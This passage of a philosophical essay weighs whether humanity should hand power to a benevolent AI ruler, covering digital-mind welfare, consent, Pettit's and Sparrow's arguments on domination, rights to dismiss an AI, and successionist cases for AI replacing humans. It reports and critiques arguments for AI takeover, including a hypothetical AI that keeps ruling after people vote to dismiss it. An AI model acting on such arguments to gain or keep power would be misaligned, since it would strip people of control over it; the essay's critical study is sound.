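The value of $c$ is a guess, because researchers have no agreed test for experience in a machine. If it were one in a trillion, the calculation would give one digital mind per human. Putting it that low would be far too confident, so doubt about AI consciousness probably isn't enough to defeat the argument. But it is also unclear what counts as one mind. If one model holds a million conversations at once, it might amount to a million minds, one mind or none. The philosopher Jeff Sebo adds that consciousness, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, and agency may not occur together in AI as they do in animals. A system might,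 for example, pursue goals skilfully without being able to suffer.

The calculation also assumes that benefits to different beings can be added up, so that enough of them outweigh almost any loss to each human. Many people reject this when the loss involves a basic right. They would not enslave one person to give a billion others a slightly better evening. Bentham's Bulldog might answer that the digital minds' interests are just as serious, since some of these minds could suffer terribly. He compares the case to disenfranchising one person to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent.

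Philosophers also disagree about whether creating happy beings makes the world better. Totalism judges a population by its total welfare. Critical-level theories count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds a certain level. In the following example, one world has a trillion lives with a welfare of 1 each, and another has 10 billion lives with a welfare of 90 each.

| | A trillion lives at welfare 1 | 10 billion lives at welfare 90 |
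|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 1,000 billion | 900 billion |
| Critical level of 5 | −4,000 billion | 850 billion |

Totalists prefer a world with a huge population whose lives are barely worth living to one with a smaller, very happy population. Philosophers call this preference the repugnant conclusion. Critical-level theorists think the crowded world is worse than an empty one. Bentham's Bulldog notes that people would probably refuse to create the crowded world even if they learned that they ought to. He considers this a reason not to leave them in charge, though many of his opponents would consider it a reason to do so.

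Person-affecting views, on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy lives, further weaken the case for a handover. Someone with such a view can still care a great deal about digital minds that will exist anyway, but she could protect them by limiting how many digital minds people create. She would see no moral loss in that limit, whereas a totalist would think it wasted nearly all the value the future could hold.

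Even if all the assumptions hold, they support treating digital minds decently, which people could do by law without giving up power. An AI ruler might also neglect digital minds, just as human rulers have often been cruel to other humans. Bentham's Bulldog relies on the ruler's virtue, so this part of his case, like the rest, depends on verifying it.

Some critics think this way of reasoning is dangerous. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AI systems. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, fears that moral standing for AI would become a pretext for putting human needs second. Such fears are reasonable when the people making the argument also build the technology. But these fears aren't evidence that digital minds can't suffer,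 and if such minds can suffer, ignoring them would be one of the errors that Bentham's Bulldog describes.

### Values that change whoever rules

Some people would reject a wise AI's conclusions simply because they prefer the values they have now. Bentham's Bulldog replies that values will either stay roughly the same for millions of years, which would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society, or drift until people today would find them alien. If nobody guides the drift, he expects the values that spread most efficiently to win, whether or not they are good. People who fear alien values therefore gain little by keeping humans in charge.

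He considers a middle course, in which people lock in a few important values and leave the rest open. He thinks this amounts to dividing space between people and reflective AI. But people can also lock in values on some subjects and leave others open. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish its commitments to human dignity and democracy, but allows most other provisions to be amended. The country's values have changed a great deal under this rule since 1949. A similar rule could protect human self-government for a long time without freezing everything else, though few constitutions have survived even 200 years.

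People may also care who changes their society's values. Many Europeans have abandoned their great-grandparents' views on religion and marriage, but they did so through their own arguments and experiences. An AI might reach better conclusions faster, but the people who had to live by those conclusions would have had no part in reaching them. How much this matters depends on whether one values the process as well as the result.

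Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people have reason to follow the values they would adopt after ideal reflection. If you would not drink from a glass once you knew it contained poison, you have a reason not to drink from it now. But that knowledge serves an aim you already have, staying alive, whereas moral reflection could change your aims. A woman might know that ten years in a convent would leave her wanting to stay for life, but that gives her little reason to enter one. He would answer that if there are objective moral truths, they describe what she ought to care about, whatever she wants now. This part of the dispute depends on whether such truths exist, and it is unclear whether more capable AI would help to settle that.

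### Whether a handover is inevitable

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that AI will eventually be so much better than people at making decisions that competition will push them out. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in an October 2026 lecture that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he urged his audience to reject this view, which he said people share because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

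Teslo describes a conversation with an AI developer at a large company. The developer didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but could see no other option after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". But whether superintelligence arrives depends partly on the work he and his colleagues do.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that every alternative to a handover he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, people who want to keep human rule can't oppose a handover while supporting everything that leads up to it.

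Competition makes it hard for any one company to stop. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that betting on the future of machines has for decades been the best predictor of an organisation's success. Teslo, whom he also quotes, reports that some AI developers want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. This is a coordination problem, which laws and treaties can sometimes solve. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because of a treaty and heavy diplomatic pressure. Advanced AI would be harder to restrain because, unlike a bomb, it earns money for its owner.

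AI may well make most decisions a million years from now, but that is no reason to hand over power this century. Bentham's Bulldog seems to allow for this, since he says only that the outcome is likely and worries that people could prevent it. His fourth premise is therefore a better reason to plan for a handover than to want one.

### Consent and legitimacy

Teslo objects that most of humanity has not consented to a handover, and she can't see what democracy would mean after one. She observes that some people in San Francisco discuss the end of human self-government casually, as if someone else had already settled the question. Williams repeats her estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, and describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public.

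The philosopher David Estlund argues that even if an AI would govern better than any parliament, that would not give it the right to rule. He calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but she still needs the patient's consent to perform it.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks it plausible that democratic participation matters only for its results. He notes that children can't vote, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments scientists develop. The cancer example is weaker support than it seems, because each patient can refuse the treatment, but nobody could refuse to live under an AI that governed the whole world. The example of children is closer, but children gain the vote at a known age, while humanity under an AI regent would have no set date for regaining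 power.

A supporter of handover could also reply that no political system has ever had everyone's consent. Nobody asked most people alive today whether they accepted their country's constitution, or whether companies should try to build superintelligence. But people who never consented to a constitution can often amend it, which is a large part of what makes it tolerable. An irrevocable arrangement needs much stronger consent at the start, because it gives people no later chance to object. It would also bind people who are not yet born.

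Bentham's Bulldog suggests ways people might come to agree to a handover. They might see how much better AI's decisions were and gradually let it make more of them. Groups with different moral views might also strike a deal, each expecting a wise AI to conclude that the group's own view was right. At least some groups would then be mistaken about what they had agreed to, and if the AI had encouraged every group's expectation, the deal would look more like fraud than consent.

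### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence could narrow several of these disputes. Researchers may find out whether they can detect hidden aims in an AI, and whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. Governments that use AI advisers will learn how often people reject good advice and what harm results. Whether competition will force people out of important decisions is also a factual question, though people's beliefs about it will influence the outcome.

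Other disputes could remain even if everyone agreed on all the facts. Someone certain that an AI would govern well might still refuse to be governed by it. No experiment can show how much self-government is worth, whether creating happy beings is a moral achievement, or how large a risk of ruin is acceptable for the sake of a much better future.

The argument about digital minds involves both a question of fact and a value judgment. Whether a machine can suffer is presumably a fact, but nobody knows how to observe it. Even if they did, people would still have to decide how to weigh the interests of a quadrillion such beings against their own.

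Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think today's AI meets his conditions, so he and most of his critics could agree not to hand over power now. Over the next few decades, he would have developers train AI to reason about ethics and give it more authority as it passed each test. But a critic who values self-government for its own sake would want people to keep the skills and legal powers they need to overrule AI, even if it passed every test.

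## Whether people would be free under a benevolent AI

Suppose a woman lives under an AI ruler that has passed every test people could devise and has never refused her anything. She chose her town, friends and religion without interference. The AI could still reverse any of those choices overnight, and nobody could stop it.

She is as free as anyone could be under what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, the idea that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. But under a rival idea, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive, she isn't free, because she has a master.

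### The slave with a kindly master

In the Persuasion interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit describes a Roman slave whose master is gentle and very easy to fool. The slave does as he likes nearly all the time, but the Romans still considered him unfree because he could do so only while his master allowed it.

Pettit's neo-republican theory defines freedom as the absence of domination. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) holds that one agent dominates another if it can interfere more or less at will in the other's choices. (Bales uses the word more narrowly, for illegitimate power.) Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it or threatening to do any of these. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as where to live and whom to associate with. Under his "eyeball test",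 people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives another case that supports the theory. A slave studies his master's moods and gets better each year at pleasing him, so the master interferes with him less and less. If freedom is only the absence of interference, this slave is becoming freer, though he seems merely to be getting better at coping with slavery. *Digital Domination* (2025) adds that a slave who expects punishment adapts his behaviour in advance, so the master can control him without doing anything. The woman under the AI might likewise have stopped asking for things she thought it would dislike, which would help explain why it had never refused her.

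Critics reply that Pettit's argument is really about security. On their view, the slave's problem is that his master might change his mind, or die and leave him to a cruel heir. An AI ruler could pose the same danger. If there were a 1% chance each year that it would turn on people, they would have about a 37% chance of getting through a century safely. At 0.1% a year, their chance of staying safe would be about 90%.

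Pettit accepts that people should worry more as interference becomes more likely. But he thinks they can also object that somebody has power over them now, however unlikely interference is. His disagreement with his critics is clearest when the risk is zero, because he would still object to that power and they would not.

### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster even if the owners were kind. His argument runs as follows:

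1. People are free only if no one has the power to interfere in their choices at will.
2. A superintelligence would have that power, because it could defeat any human attempt to limit it.
3. Kindness would affect whether it used the power, but not whether it had it.
4. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them unfree.

He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people have strong reason to stop the research that could produce it. He considers work on making it friendly a distraction.

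Sparrow argues that people would not be free even if the AI acted as a civil servant, asking them what they want and then arranging it. In Sparrow's view, a government is compatible with freedom only if its power is "hostage to reason". It must listen to its citizens, and if its arguments fail to convince them, they must be able to check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A friendly superintelligence might listen very well, but people could not remove it.

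Sparrow assumes the second premise, which he takes from other writers on superintelligence. His argument would not apply to a superintelligence that people could reliably confine or switch off, and it applies most directly to a handover.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) objects that Sparrow's reasoning would also give everyone reason to hope that God doesn't exist. God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could vote him out. Some people accept this conclusion, such as the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who compared life under God to life in North Korea. But many people who value freedom would be glad if a perfectly good God existed, and Luck thinks they should reject one of Sparrow's premises.

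Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to strike first at any alien civilisation that has, or is close to having, a superintelligent AI. In one version, humanity's own AI cannot act against human interests, and the slaughter goes ahead. In the other, the AI stops it. The second future is plainly better, although people in it have a master. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while something wise can still stop them for the right reasons.

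This shows that some things matter more than freedom from domination, but the people in the second future have still lost some freedom. Sparrow could accept that, since he allows that people might in some circumstances be right to agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise what they would lose. Luck's example also supports only limited AI rule, because an AI that could only prevent attacks on others would have been enough. People would also have to find out whether an AI was good, whereas God is good by definition. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

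### An AI that cannot want to interfere

An AI's designers might be able to guarantee its kindness, a possibility that Sparrow admits strains republican intuitions. He still regards the AI as a master if it never wants to harm people but could do so if it did. People could remain free if its design makes it impossible for it to want to harm them.

He doubts that anyone could build such a system, and fears that its fixed idea of people's interests might be wrong. He also wonders whether something with such limits would count as an agent at all. Luck convincingly answers this last doubt by pointing out that most people cannot want to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

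Pettit draws a useful distinction in a 2026 paper, although he doesn't apply it to AI. In his view, an agent in your life dominates you if it can interfere when it chooses. The mere possibility that such an agent could appear one day is not domination but a danger, to be taken as seriously as its probability deserves. A village below a dam that might burst is in danger, but the dam doesn't dominate it. An AI that truly could not form the wish to interfere would be more like the dam.

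Republican theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts. On the procedural account, power is not arbitrary if effective, commonly known rules reliably control it. An AI that could not break a published constitution might meet this standard. On the democratic account, the people affected must control the power themselves, so the same AI would fail if they could not change its constitution. The procedural account has the awkward implication that known rules could regulate people's lives down to the smallest detail without dominating them.

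The guarantee would also have to bind the AI's makers. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that won't let its user buy meat because of the norms its developer gave it. The paper argues that if anyone is coercing the user, it is mainly the people who decided how to align the assistant. A company that could still retrain a supposedly incorruptible AI ruler would therefore hold the real power over people.

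### A right to dismiss the AI

When John Stuart Mill married Harriet Taylor in 1851, he wrote a formal promise never to use the powers that English law gave a husband over his wife. She could trust him, but the promise had no legal force, so she depended on him to keep it. People would be in a similar position if an AI promised to step down whenever they asked but they had no way to force it to.

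Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a more careful arrangement, in which a superintelligent system has authority over a limited subject, such as verifying that countries comply with treaties. Human institutions have the right to suspend or dissolve the system, and they must periodically renew its mandate. Even assuming that the system is trying to do its job, Rost finds that the right to overrule it is insufficient if people can't exercise that right in practice.

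His reason is that political checks depend on people being able to judge their rulers. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still look at the inflation figures, question its governor and appoint a new one. These checks work separately, so one can make up for another. If a ruler were far more capable than its overseers, the checks would tend to fail together, because nobody could follow its explanations, assess its results or tell when to replace it.

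A right to dismiss the AI could do some good even if people couldn't enforce it. If they voted to dismiss the AI and it stayed, everyone would know it no longer ruled by consent. A well-designed AI might also respect the vote. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator during a military emergency, and he gave up the office about 16 days later. But Cincinnatus lived among Romans who could have punished him for refusing. People could not rely on similar pressure to influence an AI that didn't need their company or help.

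Rost suggests using several AI systems that check one another. Pettit's theory offers some support. He points out that drivers avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists, so drivers as a group don't dominate cyclists. AI systems that only followed rules for restraining one another might not dominate people as a group either. However, millions of AI systems might agree on a new plan within seconds, which drivers can't easily do.

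*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that if people had an enforceable right to veto an AI's actions at any time and for any reason, they would have exactly the kind of arbitrary power that republican theorists condemn. If the AI is a digital mind with its own claim to freedom, people would be its masters. The paper leaves this question open. For both sides to be free, each would need some way to check the other, which is hard to arrange when their abilities are very unequal.

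### Comparison with states and companies

Everyone already lives under a state that could overpower any one of them. Pettit thinks citizens can still be free if together they control three of the state's powers. The last column of the table applies his test to a single AI that governs the whole world.

| Power | How citizens can limit it in a state | Under one world-ruling AI |
|---|---|---|
| To keep people in its territory | A constitutional right to leave | There is nowhere else to go |
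| To single people out | General laws and independent courts | Courts could object but not restrain it |
| To choose the laws | Elections, protest and legal challenges | These work only if it accepts the result |

Pettit measures success by what he calls the tough-luck test. If the government builds a prison behind your house, you should have good reason to think you were unlucky and that the decision didn't depend on officials' ill will. Under a benevolent AI this might well be true, but you would have only the AI's assurance that it was.

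Real states often fail these tests too. A North Korean who traded their government for a kind AI would lose little freedom, if any, and gain much safety and comfort. Still, human dictators grow old and depend on soldiers who may desert them, so their subjects have some chance of becoming free that people under a permanent AI ruler might lack.

AI rule could also protect people from one another. Pettit objects to employers who can fire workers for their political views and to husbands who have legal power over their wives. An AI that enforced the law perfectly could end most of this private domination. A migrant worker whose employer had taken her passport might gain more freedom in daily life than she lost in politics. In a 1997 passage that Luck quotes, Pettit remarked that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of state he recommends.

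Another philosopher, Niko Kolodny, objects to having a master for a different reason. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks the deepest complaint is about being another person's inferior, and that this relation can hold only between individual human beings. On this view, being ruled by an AI would be less of an insult than being ruled by a king, since no human would rank above any other. Pettit holds that organisations, as well as individuals, can dominate people, so for him it matters little what kind of master people have.

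Kolodny and Pettit also disagree about whether people have to notice their inferior position. Kolodny's complaint requires them to register it, for example by feeling fear or gratitude, while Pettit thinks someone can be dominated without knowing it. If Pettit is right, finding in a survey that everyone under AI rule was content would not show that they were free.

Whether an AI would be a worse master than a state or a company depends on the state or company. Citizens of a working democracy would suffer a serious loss of freedom under an AI, because they would give up controls over their government that they actually use. The difference would be much smaller for the many people who have no such controls now.

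### Parents and children

Parents have great power over their children, and most people think this is good for the children. Luck uses this example to show that domination is sometimes acceptable. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that completely removing parents' power would damage the care and intimacy that children need. She adds that parents should raise children in the least dominating way they can.

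The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a relationship can be valuable as a whole even though one part of it is bad, so the example doesn't show that domination is harmless. Laws that gave children rights against their parents improved childhood by reducing parental power. By the same reasoning, even a good AI ruler would be better if people could limit its power.

Parental power also has limits that AI rule might lack. Courts can take children away from abusive parents, but no outside authority could free humanity from a superintelligence that mistreated it. Parents are also supposed to prepare their children to manage without them, and parents' legal authority ends on a known date.

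An AI's rule could end in this way even if people never caught up with it, since children don't have to catch up with their parents. An 18-year-old may know far less than her mother about money, health and marriage, and still has the right to make her own mistakes. Adults get this right by reaching a basic level of competence, and they keep it even when someone else is cleverer. A supporter of AI guardianship therefore has to explain which basic level of competence humanity has failed to reach, and showing that the AI is wiser isn't enough. Luck says explicitly that he isn't arguing that people are too immature to govern themselves.

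### Colonial trusteeship

After the First World War, the League of Nations put Britain, France and other powers in charge of former German and Ottoman territories. Its covenant described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and called their welfare "a sacred trust of civilisation". In theory this was like parenthood, at least for the territories the League considered most advanced, because the rulers would govern well and leave when the people were ready.

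The rulers had a large say in when their subjects were ready for independence, and they also controlled much of the preparation. South Africa held on to what is now Namibia for more than 20 years after the United Nations (UN) General Assembly declared its mandate over in 1966. The Congo, which was a colony rather than a mandate, had fewer than 30 Congolese university graduates when it became independent from Belgium in 1960. A ruler that doesn't educate its subjects can truthfully keep saying they aren't ready. Later in 1960, the General Assembly declared that inadequate preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

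A defender of AI rule could answer that colonial powers were less wise and less kind than they claimed. They took land and labour for their own benefit, whereas an AI with no such interests might govern better than its subjects could. This is a fair reply to much of the historical record, but it does not help people tell a real trustee from a false one. Sincerity is not a reliable sign either. Mill renounced his power over his wife, yet he worked for the East India Company for 35 years and defended despotism over peoples he considered backward, provided that it aimed to improve them.

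The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates bad government from foreign government with the example of a colony that its rulers mostly leave alone. After independence, the new government passes more laws and interferes more in daily life, but many people would still say that the country had become freer. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957, used a newspaper motto that went further: "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity."

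This is good evidence that people can want self-government for more than its results. It is weaker evidence about rule by AI, because colonial subjects were also rejecting a racial hierarchy in which other humans treated them as inferior. Kolodny's theory would explain that part of their anger, but the theory would not apply to a ruler that was not a person and treated all humans alike.

### Whether consent can bind later generations

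Everyone alive might agree to a handover, and people do sometimes put themselves in another's power without becoming less free. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because she set the terms and can end the arrangement tomorrow.

If Bob never returned the key, Andrea's original consent would do much less to excuse his power over her. Pettit takes this view of employment in the Persuasion interview, where he rejects the idea that a contract signed years ago makes it acceptable for one side to dominate the other now. If Andrea died and Bob kept refusing to give her grown-up daughter the key, Andrea's instructions would hardly justify his refusal. A permanent handover to AI would put everyone born after it in the daughter's position.

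Thomas Jefferson proposed a remedy for a similar problem in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He had calculated from mortality tables that by then most of the adults who had agreed to them would be dead. In a rich country today, the same reasoning would give a term of more than 30 years. The periodic renewal in Rost's arrangement would serve this purpose, provided people could still govern themselves if they voted against renewal.

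A handover to an AI ruler would take the final say over every decision away from the people who inherit it. Permanence alone can't be what is wrong with this, because every generation makes some irreversible choices for the next, for instance by burning coal or letting a language die. But people who inherit a damaged climate can still decide together what to do about it.

### Self-government as a means to good government

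Some philosophers think self-government has no value apart from its results. Richard Arneson, for example, argues that democracy is justified only if it produces better outcomes than the alternatives. On this view, the slave with the kindly master is badly off because such masters are rare and unreliable. It also implies that once a better ruler exists, people who insist on governing themselves are choosing worse results.

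Arguments for reforming democracy can lead in the same direction. Some theorists want to replace general parliaments with single-issue legislatures. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) says that one argument for this, if it succeeded, could also be extended to support decision-making that uses advanced AI. Many voters seem open to something similar. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, reports a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Replacing some politicians is much less than a handover, though, and the answers may mostly reflect people's opinions of their politicians.

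Rost considers the argument from results the strongest case for AI rule, but argues that it is weak because someone has to judge the results independently. A very capable ruler could influence the measures by which people assess it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still reflected what people cared about. People can tell for themselves whether they are hungry, so this worry is less serious for basic needs than for education, culture or the treatment of digital minds, where a population could do badly for generations without realising it.

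*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by whoever is most likely to make correct decisions, don't apply when the ruler is an AI. But it also argues that every form of epistocracy gives a people too little opportunity to achieve anything morally important together. If an AI had abolished slavery in the British Empire in 1787, it would have spared enslaved people nearly half a century of suffering, but there would have been no successful public campaign to be proud of. The enslaved people would surely have preferred the AI. The objection is more persuasive where waiting for people to act would not prolong such suffering.

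## Whether preferring human rule is a prejudice

Objections to AI rule usually assume that people have good reason to mind losing their place. Successionists doubt this. They would see little to regret in AI taking over if it were better than humanity in the ways that count, and some of them consider such regret a bias. Teslo doesn't think the view is common, though she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. But people who would never accept extinction also have to answer the successionist argument, and they may find it hard to explain why humans, rather than some wiser being, should be in charge.

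### Descendants, destiny and purpose

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls future machines our "mind children" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) and says we should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expects people to arrange a comfortable retirement first, in which "tame" superintelligences look after them for a while, as grown children look after elderly parents, but he thinks the future belongs to the "wild" ones that nobody constrains.

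His earlier paper, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), gives people a larger role. The United States would gradually lower its retirement age towards birth, until taxes on robot companies supported nearly everyone. Only humans would vote. Although Moravec regards the superior machines as humanity's children, he has few qualms about keeping them in "disenfranchised bondage", since people could build them to enjoy it. Anyone who wanted to become a machine without limits would receive a severance payment and have to leave Earth. Humans would keep the final say on Earth, and their successors would inherit the rest of the universe.

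The philosopher John Danaher makes a milder case in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that creating such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. That may be a reason to have artificial heirs as well as human ones, but not instead of them. The comparison with children is also a problem for successionists who think species loyalty is a bias, because favouring AI as our offspring means favouring it for being one of us.

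Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave Patel four reasons in an interview:

1. No government or shared view directs humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

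The successors could be AI systems or AI-augmented people. Sutton ranks their arrival with the formation of stars and the beginning of life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could design others. He says we can choose whether to celebrate them as our offspring or be horrified by them as strangers. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he again called AI an inevitable step in the development of the universe, and in the abstract he recommended embracing it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

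Patel accepted the four steps but objected that kinship is not enough. Nazis were human too, he said, and nobody should feel comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the world today, and warned against feeling entitled to the future because we were here first. He also agreed that change should be voluntary, but this is hard to reconcile with its being inevitable, because people can only volunteer for something they can refuse. His fourth step is doubtful within our own species, since legislators are not generally the most intelligent people, but humanity's dominance over other animals supports it.

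In *The Silicon Man*, an essay in the magazine Arena, Ginevra Davis suggests that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life. She borrows Elon Musk's idea that humanity is a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and loads its main software. A finch's beak is for cracking nuts although nobody designed it, and she thinks our species could have a purpose in the same sense. She accepts that this purpose must also be good. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people discovering that aliens had bred them for food, which would give them a purpose that few would embrace. Davis admits that the most tenuous part of her case is the claim that the successor will be good. She is betting that if anything really matters, a greater mind will be able to find it, and that if nothing does, we will have lost nothing by trying.

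The comparison with the finch fails, because a finch's beak is for cracking nuts only in the sense that cracking nuts helped earlier finches survive. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so it can't have helped earlier humans survive and can't explain why we evolved. Davis's bet also leaves out the possibility that things matter to people without mattering to the universe. A man whose children die because of an indifferent machine has lost something, whether or not their deaths matter to the universe.

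### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues more carefully and reaches a more drastic conclusion. He assumes that people will be able to build conscious minds with whatever morally relevant traits they choose, and that they can fairly easily leave out cruelty, irrational desires and the decline that comes with old age.

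Shiller starts from a judgement that many people share, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations. This seems wrong even though the people who suffer would never have been born under a different policy. If we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small gain, Shiller argues, we should also make it much better when we would have to give up comparatively little. He doubts that anyone can justify accepting the first principle and rejecting the second.

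Suppose the land and energy that support one human life with a welfare of 50 could support five artificial lives with a welfare of 90 each. Shiller thinks the "good and decent thing" would then be for humanity to replace itself. He rules out force and suicide, and does not want to bar anyone from having children. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company.

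One objection is that flaws and obstacles give human life its depth. He replies that designers could give AI whichever flaws do this, and that it would be remarkable luck if evolution had given humans exactly the right amount of misery. Medicine might perfect human beings instead, but he expects this to be harder than designing new beings from scratch, and humans would still need a great deal of food and space. Others value humanity for adding to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could vary far more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain.

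Shiller's argument is weakest on the harm to people alive now, which he discusses mainly in terms of comfort and company. Many people would regard the end of humanity as a very great loss, even if they lived out their own lives in luxury. He calls this attachment to humanity understandable but finds no strong justification for it, and compares it to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. The harm is small only if he is right to discount what people want for their species.

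### The charge of speciesism

The strongest case for successionism can be put in four steps:

1. The value of a life depends on what it contains, such as happiness, love and understanding, and not on the species of whoever lives it.
2. AI could have more of these things than humans do.
3. A future that belonged to such AI could therefore be better than a human one.
4. To prefer the human future anyway, just because it is human, is a bias in favour of one's own group.

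The usual name for this bias is speciesism. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Peter Singer repeats his claim that people discount the interests of animals merely because they are not human, and that this parallels racism and sexism in important respects. He was replying to Shelly Kagan, who suggests that a being's interests might count more if it belongs to a species whose typical adults are persons. On that view human infants would count fully, and presumably so would members of any kind of AI whose typical members were persons.

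A sceptic could deny that AI will ever be conscious, but she would have to change her mind if evidence showed that it was. She could also point out that the argument is about who should exist, not who should govern, since having a wonderful life doesn't qualify anyone to rule people whose lives are worse.

### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams (not the Williams who criticises handoverism) rejects the charge of bias in *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006. He agrees that humans have no special importance to the universe, because he thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important. People who put humans first need only mean that humans matter more to us. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking how rational or self-aware they are.

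Critics want a better reason for preferring human rule than "they're human", and usually propose traits such as self-awareness. Williams asks why those traits should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, being human should count too, because we also value that. If the world is simply better for containing them, the critic is relying on the cosmic point of view again. Shiller could answer, without taking that view, that an artificial life would be better for the being who lived it. That is a fair answer, but it does not explain why existing people should make way for that being.

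Williams also argues against the idea that we should correct our sympathies by imagining an impartial observer who takes on all the world's suffering equally. He thinks anyone who did this even for a few seconds would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu reply that such an observer would also feel the world's happiness. Christopher Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers for Williams that happiness would be little consolation to anyone who felt all that pain. This is a guess about how a hypothetical mind would react, and the case against the charge of bias doesn't depend on it.

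Williams's best-known example is about aliens who are reasonable, extremely benevolent and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence is destabilising, so they plan to painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their other peculiarities. Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters would campaign under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks they would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea comparable to a Basque separatist's loyalty to the Basques. We already act on this idea, but we rarely have to state it because no other creature on Earth can argue for its own species.

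Williams allows that the collaborators could be right if humans and aliens had to live together under principles that both accepted. He then supposes that the aliens, after studying human history fairly, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator who has decided to give her own species no special weight could not trust her reluctance to agree, because it might be another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

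He considers the question legitimate because ethical reasons have to start from concerns that people can have. Nobody can justify humanity by a standard outside all human concerns, so the lack of such a justification doesn't count against humanity. Taking humanity's side doesn't excuse everything humans do, and he accepts that critics of speciesism often have a point about how people treat animals.

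These aliens closely resemble the wise AI to which Bentham's Bulldog would give most high-stakes decisions. But the aliens arrive uninvited, whereas people would have to build the AI, so they can take humanity's side simply by not building it.

### Whether the same reasoning would excuse racism

A segregationist could also ask his white neighbours which side they were on, and the question would settle nothing. Williams replies that racism works differently. Few racists thought skin colour was a reason in itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made the false and convenient claim that black people were less intelligent or less moral. Concern for human beings doesn't depend on such false claims. According to Grau, Savulescu objects that the difference is accidental, because a racist could drop the false claims and say that race simply matters to him. Grau answers that Williams was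 describing how these attitudes usually work. But the racist in Savulescu's example would still be wrong, so the description can't be the whole defence.

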